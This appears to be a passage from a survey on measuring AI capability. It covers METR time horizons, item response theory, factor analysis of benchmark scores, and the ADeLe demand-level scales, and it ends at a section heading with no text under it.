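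### When a horizon is a valid measure

Nguyen and Fithian regard the time horizon as one case of *capability anchoring*, which expresses ability in the units of some outside property of the tasks. They list five conditions for this to work:

- The tasks represent the real work that people care about.
- One number for each system and one for each task describe the results well.
- Human time has the same objective meaning for every task, and the testers have measured it well.
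- Human time predicts which tasks AI systems fail (*predictiveness*).
- Equal steps in human time mean equal steps in difficulty, or the analyst can correct for the difference (*comparability*).

They test only predictiveness and comparability, and assume that METR's suite meets the conditions on representative tasks, single numbers and the meaning of human time.

When predictiveness is weak, a small improvement in the success rate can greatly lengthen the horizon. If the slope of the curve is 0.6, a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55% on tasks of a given length makes the horizon 1.26 times as long. If the slope is 0.1, the same rise makes it four times as long. Predictiveness is strong on METR's suite as a whole but weak for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, where comparability also fails.

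### BRIDGE: from difficulty to human time

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) first fits the two-parameter IRT model to AI systems' results on several benchmarks, without using any human times, and then compares the estimated difficulties with human times for 170 METR tasks. The logarithm of human time rises roughly linearly with difficulty ($R^2=0.81$), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26. A task that takes people ten times as long is therefore about 2.8 units harder.

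This line can then be used to predict human times for a benchmark that has none. Liu and colleagues tested this on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges with records of how long the first human team took. The predicted time was between half and twice the actual time for 92.3% of the challenges, though the $R^2$ was only 0.45. They had to leave out challenges that no model solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions matched people's rough time categories better than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

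BRIDGE puts the doubling time of the horizon at about six months. Liu and colleagues describe this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent, because BRIDGE uses METR's own tasks to convert difficulty to hours. If each unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 5.1 instead of 2.26, the same gains in ability would give a doubling time of three months.

The straight line in BRIDGE and the flat stretch found by Nguyen and Fithian contradict each other less than they seem to. METR's original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, which is almost 16 doublings, and the flat stretch covers about four of them. A line can fit the whole range well even if it is wrong over a quarter of that range. An $R^2$ of 0.81 also allows large errors. If the tasks were spread evenly over the logarithmic scale, the typical error in human time would be about a factor of four.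 Nguyen and Fithian also find that difficulty is nearly linear outside the flat stretch.

The two findings conflict for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. If these tasks are about equally hard for AI systems, BRIDGE must predict similar human times for them, even though the longest take people fifteen times as long as the shortest. Liu and colleagues fitted only a straight line, so their analysis could not have detected this. The spline is the better guide for short tasks, while BRIDGE's conversion is safer for comparing groups of tasks that differ widely in length.

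### Whose working time?

How long a task takes depends on who does it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with uncertain human times. An error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. METR estimates human times from successful attempts only, and accounting for failed ones raises the horizons by 28–47%. The time horizons take to double changes by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all human times by the same factor only shifts the trend up or down on a logarithmic scale. It could change more if METR gave the harder tasks to more able people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

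The effect can be large for mathematical problems. The website Project Euler publishes problems that require both mathematics and programming, and records how long after publication each user solves them. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) used 3,840 attempts by 26 configurations of AI models on 50 recent problems. They measured each problem's difficulty as the geometric mean of the five fastest human times, then recalculated the horizons with other numbers of solvers. The table gives 50% horizons in hours.

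| Human solvers counted | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest one | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Fastest five | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Fastest twenty | 17.9 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Fastest fifty | 107 | 37.5 | 44.9 |

Changing which human solvers are used multiplies GPT-5.4's horizon by 40 and reverses the order of Opus and Gemini, even though every AI result stays the same. Holmes and Schmitt prefer the five fastest solvers because the clock starts when the site publishes a problem, so slower times may include hours before the solver looked at it. Even with the five fastest, only three or four of the 50 problems have human times above the strongest models' horizons, so the horizons are based on little data. The longest horizon doubled about every 75 days, but this estimate comes from a line fitted to only seven models.

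Holmes and Schmitt also tried a different curve, which assumes that a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each unit of human working time. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon. This curve fits GPT-5.4's results on Project Euler very well but fits poorly on METR's suite, where Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 9% of its 50% horizon. One likely reason is that METR's tasks of equal length vary more in how hard they are for AI.

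Another comparison used the amount of text a model generates for each correct answer, including its failed attempts. For 20 of 25 configurations, this amount rises more slowly than human time. For GPT-5.4, a problem that takes people ten times as long needs about 4.4 times as much text. However, the calculation excludes problems that a model solves less than half the time.

### Horizons in other domains

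An AI system has a different horizon in each domain. GPT-5's horizon is 34 minutes on Project Euler, a quarter of its horizon on METR's suite. Claude Opus 4.6's is 3.4 hours on Project Euler and almost 12 hours on METR's suite. Part of the gap arises because the human times for Project Euler come from the five fastest solvers, a far more select group than METR's paid professionals. Using the twenty fastest solvers instead removes most of the gap for Opus.

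METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, though the data for many of them were less robust than the data for software. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, so no single task length marks the limit of what a system can do across all kinds of work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

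In some domains, human time may not measure difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found little connection across a broad range of workplace tasks. Robots may also struggle with tasks that people do in seconds, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may need a difficulty scale based on some other property of tasks.

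### Does ability have a unit?

Lewis argues that a system with an eight-hour horizon need not be twice as able as one with a four-hour horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice that of Opus 4.5, so if ability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis offers another explanation for the exponential growth. METR tests each system on the whole suite, so a system's total score nearly determines its estimated ability. In METR's formula, that ability is the logarithm of the system's horizon. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on the suite, so steady gains in the score appear as exponential growth in the horizon. The exponential growth may reflect how people work more than how AI improves, because in a common psychometric model, the time a person needs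 for a task grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability.

One reply is that time is the right unit because employers pay for labour by the hour, and a system that can do a week's work is worth more than one that can do a day's. Lewis takes this argument seriously, but points out that by this measure a child who goes from multiplication tables to a doctorate in mathematics has improved by many orders of magnitude, and few people would describe the change that way.

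Lewis thinks better statistics don't settle the question. The Rasch model gives equal steps, but these are steps in the odds of answering test questions correctly, and nobody knows how those odds relate to general ability. *Mokken scaling* assumes only that success rises with ability, so it fits more kinds of data, but it can only rank systems.

The same problem affects claims that progress sped up in 2024. METR's suite combines very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks discriminate more sharply, steady progress will seem to accelerate when the best models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. The Epoch index also gained many new reasoning benchmarks around that time, with higher discriminations than the old ones. Lewis concedes that the evidence is far from conclusive, but if both measures have the same flaw, their agreement is weaker support for a real acceleration.

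Lewis's objection does not affect every finding about time horizons. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are equally hard for AI systems, they remain so on any scale that keeps the order of difficulties, so the flat stretch is not just an artifact of the logistic curve. The straight line over the rest of the range does depend on that curve. METR's doubling times are also still valid for task length, but they can't show that ability itself is growing exponentially.

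## Whether one order of difficulty holds for all systems

METR's scale gives a two-hour task the same difficulty for every AI system, and the Rasch model likewise gives each item a single difficulty. This works only if items that are harder for one system are also harder for the others. Otherwise, an ability score poorly predicts which items a system will solve, and an item's difficulty is only an average of values that differ between systems.

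### What a single order requires

Under the two-parameter model, one item can be harder than another for a weak agent but easier for a strong one. The model still puts the agents in a single order, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. An agent with higher ability has a higher chance of success on every item, and two agents of equal ability have equal chances on each item.

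Agents A and B from the invented example break this rule. A solves a number series at level 8 but fails a planning item at level 5, while B does the opposite.

Real models can differ in the same way. Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The total scores of two Llama 3 versions, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differ by only seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy does better on questions about adjective order and Smaug on logic puzzles with three objects. The sample contains about 900,000 pairs of models, so some would differ like this by chance, and patterns across the whole sample matter more than any one pair.

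A single order of difficulty fails most clearly when people and AI systems take the same tests. Most people solve nearly all the abstract visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but score close to chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many language models do the reverse. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people from outside the field get 22%, slightly less than random guessing would, and the best models get about 95%.

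### Looking for a second ability

A *residual* is the difference between an agent's actual result and the result a fitted model predicts. Suppose the series items and the planning items have the same fitted difficulties. A model with one ability then predicts 65% for agent A in both domains, so A's residuals average +25 points on series and −25 on planning. One agent's residuals could be due to chance. But if agents that do unexpectedly well on one planning item also tend to do unexpectedly well on the others, those items share something that the single ability leaves out.

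*Principal component analysis* looks for such patterns in the table of scores. Psychologists have used related methods since Charles Spearman's work on the general factor of intelligence in 1904. The analyst rescales every benchmark to a variance of 1 and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first component. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If $K$ benchmarks all have the same positive correlation $r$ with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

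$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the largest component accounts for 54% of the variance. A component that accounts for half the variance therefore sounds stronger than it is, since at that correlation the scores on one benchmark account for only a quarter of the variance in another. Random numbers also produce a largest component, so analysts compare each component with those from random tables of the same shape, a check called *parallel analysis*.

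*Multidimensional IRT* puts several abilities into the model itself. Agent $j$ has abilities $\theta_{j1},\dots,\theta_{jK}$, and item $i$ has a separate discrimination for each:

$$p_i(\theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_{i1}\theta_{j1}+\dots+a_{iK}\theta_{jK}-d_i)}}$$

The number $d_i$ sets how much ability the item requires overall. With a single ability, $d_i$ equals $a_ib_i$ and the formula reduces to the two-parameter model.

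Suppose a series item has discriminations of 1 and 0 and a $d_i$ of 1, and a planning item has discriminations of 0 and 1 and a $d_i$ of 0. An agent with abilities 2 and −1 solves the series item 73% of the time and the planning item 27% of the time. An agent with abilities 0.5 and 0.5 solves the series item 38% of the time and the planning item 62% of the time, so the series item is the harder one for this agent. If an item has positive discriminations for both abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, because the formula adds the weighted abilities.

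Adding abilities to the model also adds choices that must be settled by convention. One can replace two abilities with their sum and difference, adjust the discriminations to match, and get exactly the same probabilities. The answers alone therefore can't show whether the "real" abilities are series and planning or something else.

### Evidence from benchmark scores

Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on one benchmark and on another. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks from the same category rank about a fifth of all pairs of models in opposite orders, and two from different categories about a quarter. Whether two benchmarks cover the same subject therefore makes only a small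 difference. Like the index's correlation with time horizons, these correlations are partly due to the general rise in scores over time, and Epoch AI warns that they might be lower among models released close together.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explains about half the variance and gives similar positive weights to all the main benchmarks. The second is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gives positive weight to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weight to video understanding tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. However, Epoch AI filled in many missing scores from the nearest neighbours in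 the data, which could have made models from the same family look more alike.

A larger table gives a similar result. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. They hid some scores and predicted them using different numbers of components. Two components gave the smallest error, and their final method has a median error of 4.6 points. All 133 benchmarks have the same sign on the first component. On the second component, four of the top five models are again Claude models, and competition mathematics is at the opposite end. The two analyses agree less about agents, because web-search tests fall on the same side as mathematics here.

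Zhu (2026) shows in *One Capability or Many?* that the answer can depend on which test is used to detect a second ability. The data covered 96 configurations of frontier models, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks with tools. The first component explains 79.4% of the variance, and only that component passes parallel analysis.

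Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from those on the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden ones, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but statistically clear, and a similar one appears for most of the other benchmarks. Three factors predict better than the average with linear methods, which fit best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

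Parallel analysis was a hard test for a second component to pass here. The twelve rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of 12, and the first component accounted for 9.53 of it. To pass, the second component needed 1.57 of the remaining 2.47, or almost two thirds, but it had only 0.91. The failure to find a second factor is therefore weak evidence against a modest second ability, and the prediction test is better evidence on that question.

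### Adding people to the scale

A 2026 extension of the Epoch index includes human baselines, from average people to committees of experts, and estimates four abilities for every test-taker. The benchmarks that depend most purely on one ability suggest that the four are solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks as an agent, and answering the kinds of questions found in older tests. The best AI models rank above every human group in science, but in abstract puzzles they rank below both skilled non-specialists and experts. The four-ability model predicts held-out scores far better than a single index does.

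Only 6% of the table has entries, however, and the scores alone did not determine the four abilities. Repeated fits produced different sets of axes until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, the positions of the human groups differed in four of the ten runs, mainly on the agent axis. The case for these four axes is therefore much weaker than the strong case against a single scale for people and AI.

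### Evidence from single questions

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fits multidimensional IRT to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two main abilities, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety, without using any information about what each benchmark was for. The table gives correlations between these abilities and scores on five of the benchmarks. The direction of an axis is arbitrary, and here lower values on the safety axis mean safer behaviour, so a strong negative correlation means that a benchmark rewards safe behaviour.

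| Benchmark | Intended subject | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ is classed as a safety benchmark, but its questions require a model to keep track of who did what, and its scores almost entirely reflect reasoning ability. WMDP fits a single scale least well, because models score higher when they don't supply dangerous knowledge. Better reasoners therefore tend to score lower, and WMDP's items would have negative discrimination on a scale of reasoning.

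Six of the 16 benchmarks test reasoning and the other ten come from a safety suite, so these two abilities are to be expected. Ai2 says a different mix of benchmarks could produce others. BenchMIRT correctly predicts 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumes a model does about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark. The simpler method also ignores how hard each question is, so this comparison doesn't show that two abilities are better than one. A comparison with single-ability IRT would be fairer.

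In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did compare such structures, using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In their preferred *bifactor* model, each item depends on a general ability and one specific to its benchmark. Given one correct and one incorrect held-out answer, this model assigns the correct one a higher probability of being right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a model with only a general ability. They conclude that a strong general factor exists but that a single ability is not enough.

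The choice matters most for the highest-ranked models. Only one of the leaderboard's top 1% of models stays in the top 1% when Hardy and colleagues rank by general ability, after adjusting for differences between contributors and training methods. The benchmark-specific abilities are also hard to interpret. Flexible statistical models could still fit well after items were randomly reshuffled between benchmarks, so the benchmark an item belongs to explains only part of what it has in common with other items. Pairs of items also remained correlated under every structure tested, which violates local independence.

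Some of what remains may not be ability at all. Luo and colleagues extend the Rasch model by giving every model and every item a position on a two-dimensional map:

$$\ln\frac{p_i(\theta_j)}{1-p_i(\theta_j)}=\theta_j-b_i-\lVert z_j-w_i\rVert$$

Here $z_j$ is the position of model $j$ and $w_i$ is the position of item $i$. The chance of success falls as the distance between them grows. Items close together on the map are easier for the same models.

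On this map, the 250 items of a navigation task form two separate groups, the 145 whose correct answer is "No" and the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". Some models are apparently more inclined than others to say yes. Similar grouping appears in other tasks, and it is stronger when the examiner compares the probabilities of the labels A, B, C and D rather than those of the full answers. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but removing the estimated effect of answer type moved them hundreds of ranks in opposite directions.

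A poor fit to one ability is therefore not yet evidence of a second one. Similarly, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, rejects a single factor for the benchmark but cannot determine what the additional dimensions represent.

### One ability, or many improved at once

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a dominant first component. In the "deep" reading, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" reading, models have many separate abilities that require separate work, but developers improve them all at the same time because customers want them all.

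Both readings predict similar correlations. Suppose the abilities behind twelve benchmarks are related only because they all improve over time, and release date accounts for half the variance in each. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.5, and the first principal component accounts for 54% of the variance, close to what Epoch AI found.

In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variance in the leading factor. Adjusting for date lowers that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error for the drop includes zero. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Since both shares remain large after adjustment, something other than release date must also link the scores.

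Model size may explain part of the correlation between tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) finds that the average correlation among 19 BBH tasks falls from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters. This is consistent with the deep reading, in which larger models have more of one general ability. It is also consistent with the contingent reading, because a larger model has more room to learn many separate things, and developers who can afford large models can also pay for more varied training data.

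Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and agentic work and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Results from Hardy and colleagues also support this reading. Instruction-tuned models have a much higher benchmark-specific ability on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but a lower one on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. The MuSR estimate is much less stable, though, and models with different tuning may differ in other ways too. General ability also rises reliably with model size, so both readings have some support.

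The difference matters when extending a difficulty scale to new subjects. On the deep reading, a system's position on the scale should also predict its results in a domain that nobody trained it for, whereas on the contingent reading, the common order lasts only as long as developers keep improving the domains together. Epoch AI suggests testing which reading is right with an unusual benchmark that no model has seen in training, but concedes that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

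### The objection from a changing population

The ADeLe Team, whose own method rates tasks on scales set in advance, objects to any use of factor analysis for AI. Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis, but separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each. The team argues that factor analysis needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests. The structure of human abilities changes little over time, and psychologists spent decades building varied tests. By contrast, AI developers replace their systems every few months, and most collections of benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks.

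The argument about populations rests on the fact that factor analysis detects only differences between agents. If nearly all models of a generation have an ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability explains no variance and produces no factor. For example, practically every current language model can write grammatical English, so grammar would not appear as a factor, although a model without it would fail almost every test.

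As evidence, the ADeLe Team cites three studies that found three factors, one factor and two components. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Epoch AI's second component was borderline and so hardly contradicts the finding of one factor. Zhu also notes that the count depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data, and cites another study that found eight.

The scale of the scores matters too. Kearns first found a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, but a model that included parameter counts and used the log-odds of success split it into factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of that variance. Kearns credits the improvement to separating size from ability. Yet using log-odds without the parameter counts gives almost the same split, so the split seems to come mostly from the change of scale.

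Krakauer looked directly for changes in the population. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialised abilities underneath. But removing a component with nearly equal weights forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero. With five benchmarks of similar variance, the average correlation then has to be about −1/4, whether or not there are specialised abilities.

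There is also some evidence of stability. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a structure learned on older models to predict newer models' scores, two components still worked best. This result covers only existing benchmarks, so it doesn't answer the complaint about diversity. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) supports that complaint. It finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, and treats this partly as a sign that the benchmarks measure much the same thing.

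Language models can have one to three abilities and still be uneven, although the ADeLe Team calls these two claims inconsistent. If the first component explains half the variance, the other half is left for strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks.

The rest of the objection is sound, but it weakens evidence for a single order of difficulty more than evidence against one. A single factor in today's models is weak evidence that one order will hold for the next generation or for tasks outside the benchmarks. A second pattern that improves predictions on held-out data is good evidence against a single order among the models tested, even if the population later changes. Such patterns appear, but among language models they are usually small enough for one score to predict most benchmark results reasonably well.

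## Difficulty levels set in advance on separate scales

If the items' order of difficulty differs between AI systems, an examiner can rate each item's difficulty separately for every capability it requires. The ADeLe Team (short for "annotated demand levels") does this with 18 scales, which it defined without using any AI system's results. Each scale covers one capability and has a written rubric for rating an item's *demand level*, or how much of that capability the item requires.

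The method first appeared in a preprint in March 2025. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports results for 15 language models on 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?*, whose first author is also called Zhou, is by a different group.

### The scales and their levels

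Eleven scales cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe or want. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday life. The last two cover things that make an item harder without requiring more of any capability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues define *volume* as proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs. For example, ten simple additions that must all be right have more volume than one addition but don't require more skill at arithmetic.

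A separate rating, *unguessability*, is the percentage chance that a guess fails, which is 75 for a question with four options.

Levels run from 0 to 5, and level 5 also includes anything harder. Each rubric describes every level and gives three example items for each. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to stages of education. To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues also use a rule of thumb that puts an item at level $l$ if $l$ is the lowest number for which at least 95% of random samples of $10^l$ people would include someone who solves it. If a share $p$ of people can solve the item, a sample of $n$ people includes at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which gives the last column of the table.

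| Level | Label | Stage of education | Share of people who would solve the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 95% or more |
| 1 | Very low | Elementary school | 26–95% |
| 2 | Low | Middle school | 3–26% |
| 3 | Intermediate | High school | 0.3–3% |
| 4 | High | Undergraduate | 0.03–0.3% |
| 5 | Very high | Graduate | Below 0.03% |

### Rating the items

The language model GPT-4o rates the items. It receives one rubric and one item at a time, reasons step by step and ends with a whole number from 0 to 5. Doing this for every item and scale produced 289,944 ratings. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues give the full ratings of three items: one about a population, one about a Baron Todd and one about a 58-year-old man. The table shows ten of the 18 scales.

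| Scale | Population | Baron Todd | 58-year-old man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Applied sciences, including medicine | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Natural sciences | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Atypicality | 0 | 3 | 3 |
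| Volume | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items on each scale, with three people per item. They discussed ratings that differed by two or more levels until they agreed, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the people before discussion and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o, on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings as scattered as random ones. By the standard formula, 0.86 on a six-level scale still allows a typical gap of nearly one level.

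When GPT-4o and the human raters differed by two levels or more on an item's highest-rated scale, GPT-4o always gave the higher rating. For example, it rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied sciences, while the human raters gave it 0. Agreement with the human consensus depended somewhat on which model did the rating. It was 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3, another large model, and 0.74 for a small Llama model.

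### From ratings to abilities

Items that demand only one ability would measure it most cleanly, but they are rare, so Zhou and colleagues use an item for level $l$ of a scale if its rating there is $l$ and none of its other ratings is higher. All three items in the table are rated 2 for identifying relevant information, but only the population question counts towards a model's curve on that scale, because the other two have ratings of 3 and 5 on other scales.

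They then plot the model's success rate at each level, fit a falling logistic curve and take the area under it as the ability, which is usually close to the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, 3,785 items qualify for the natural sciences scale. The model solves 62% of them, and its ability on the scale is 4.3. Adding many copies of the hardest items would lower that percentage but would not change the curve, so the ability would stay the same.

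A model's measured ability can still change if the examiner replaces items with others of the same level. An item at level 4 for both natural sciences and quantitative reasoning counts on both curves, so a model may do badly on the natural sciences curve because of the mathematics. The item counts for the 18 curves add up to about 50,600, so the average item appears on three of them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their selection depends on how the demands are correlated in the battery.

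The strongest models have abilities above 5, where the scales have no separate levels. These values are extrapolations, and they partly depend on an assumption in the fit that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20. That assumed point carries half the weight in the fit.

### What the profiles show about models

A model's 18 abilities form its *ability profile*. Zhou and colleagues find that abilities on the knowledge scales depend mostly on model size. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, are clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning. More surprisingly, they are also better at identifying relevant information and at understanding people's minds. The evidence for this last result is the weakest, because only 343 items qualify for that scale, 13 of them at level 5.

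In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, abilities grew little from the second-largest model to the largest. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns to size, but the evidence is only suggestive because one family has five models and the other has four.

The profiles are most useful for explaining scores that seem to conflict. One of the DeepSeek models, with 14 billion parameters, solves 90.5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 13.3% of the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, though both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative and logical reasoning are 4.5 and 4.3. A typical GSM8K item has demands of 2 and 1 on these scales, while a typical hard OlymMATH item has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. The model also solves slightly less of GPQA (59.1%) than of OlymMATH's easier half (61.8%). GPQA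 demands less reasoning but far more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences.

### What the benchmarks measure

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its designers say it tests. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark *sensitive* to a capability if its items' levels on the scale for that capability have an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it *specific* if the average level is below 2 for every capability it is not meant to test. None of the 20 benchmarks is both sensitive and specific.

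The Civil Service Examination benchmark, for example, is meant to test logical reasoning, but its items vary enough only in how much knowledge of applied and social sciences they require. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but is sensitive only to attention and scanning, which a model needs to find the right figures in a patient's notes. Six benchmarks are not sensitive to any capability, and GPT-4o solves more than 95% of the items in four of them.

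This result depends partly on the choice of scales and thresholds. Several of the benchmarks are presented as tests of reasoning about time, which has no scale, so Zhou and colleagues judged them on quantitative and logical reasoning. A benchmark could therefore fail even if it tested reasoning about time well.

The supplement applies the same analysis to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper that tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. The models' success rates collapsed as the puzzles grew, and many readers took this as proof that the models could not reason. Zhou and colleagues find that enlarging the puzzles mainly increases their volume, while the reasoning demands stay at about levels 2 to 4. A person who knows how to move eight discs also knows how to move twelve, but has many more chances to make a mistake.

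### Predicting success on new items

Anyone can rate a new item before a model attempts it, so the ratings can be used to predict whether the model will succeed. Ordinary item response theory needs results on the item first. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a predictor that combines many decision trees, to estimate the chance of success from an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability.

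Predictions are scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success was given a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting a model's average score for every item. On new items from familiar tasks, the random forests average 0.84. A Llama model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question, does equally well. However, it took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds once the ratings existed. The forest's predicted probabilities are also more accurate, with an average error of about one percentage point instead of four.

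The demand levels have a clearer advantage on unfamiliar material. When Zhou and colleagues left whole tasks out of the training data, the forests scored 0.81, the fine-tuned model 0.79, and a third predictor, based on the average meaning of a question's words, 0.74. When they left out whole benchmarks, the forests fell to 0.75 and the other two lost much more. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues attribute the forests' fall mainly to the reasoning models, so the method may predict today's models less well than the average suggests.

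GPT-4o is the most predictable of the 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. The selection of items could be the reason. Zhou and colleagues removed about 12% of the items because two automatic graders disagreed on whether GPT-4o's answers were right, and these may have been the items on which its success was hardest to predict. GPT-4o also rated the items, but this probably doesn't explain the result, since it remains the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 does the rating.

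### How much a single dimension predicts

Zhou and colleagues criticise one-dimensional difficulty scales because a single number combines different reasons for failure. Their comparisons partly test this criticism. The table gives average AUROC for random forests with different inputs.

| Ratings used | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
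| Five scales and unguessability | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Volume, atypicality and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Volume is a rough version of METR's measure, the logarithm of human working time. Even combined with two other ratings, it predicts success much less well than the full set. This supports the criticism for question-and-answer benchmarks, but it is not a fair test of METR's scale. The volumes were GPT-4o's estimates from the text, not measured human times, and few of these questions would take anyone hours. METR's tasks take from seconds to many hours, so differences in time can predict success much better there.

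The last row, for which GPT-4o just rated how difficult each item was, is more awkward for the method. The full set of scales beats this single rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks, where five well-chosen scales plus unguessability do almost as well as the full set. Most of the 18 scales therefore add little to prediction on new benchmarks and are mainly useful for explaining why a model fails. Zhou and colleagues reply that no small selection would suit every model. For example, logical reasoning is the second most useful rating for predicting the Llama models' performance but is not among the ten most useful for the DeepSeek models.

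### Researchers' choices in the scales

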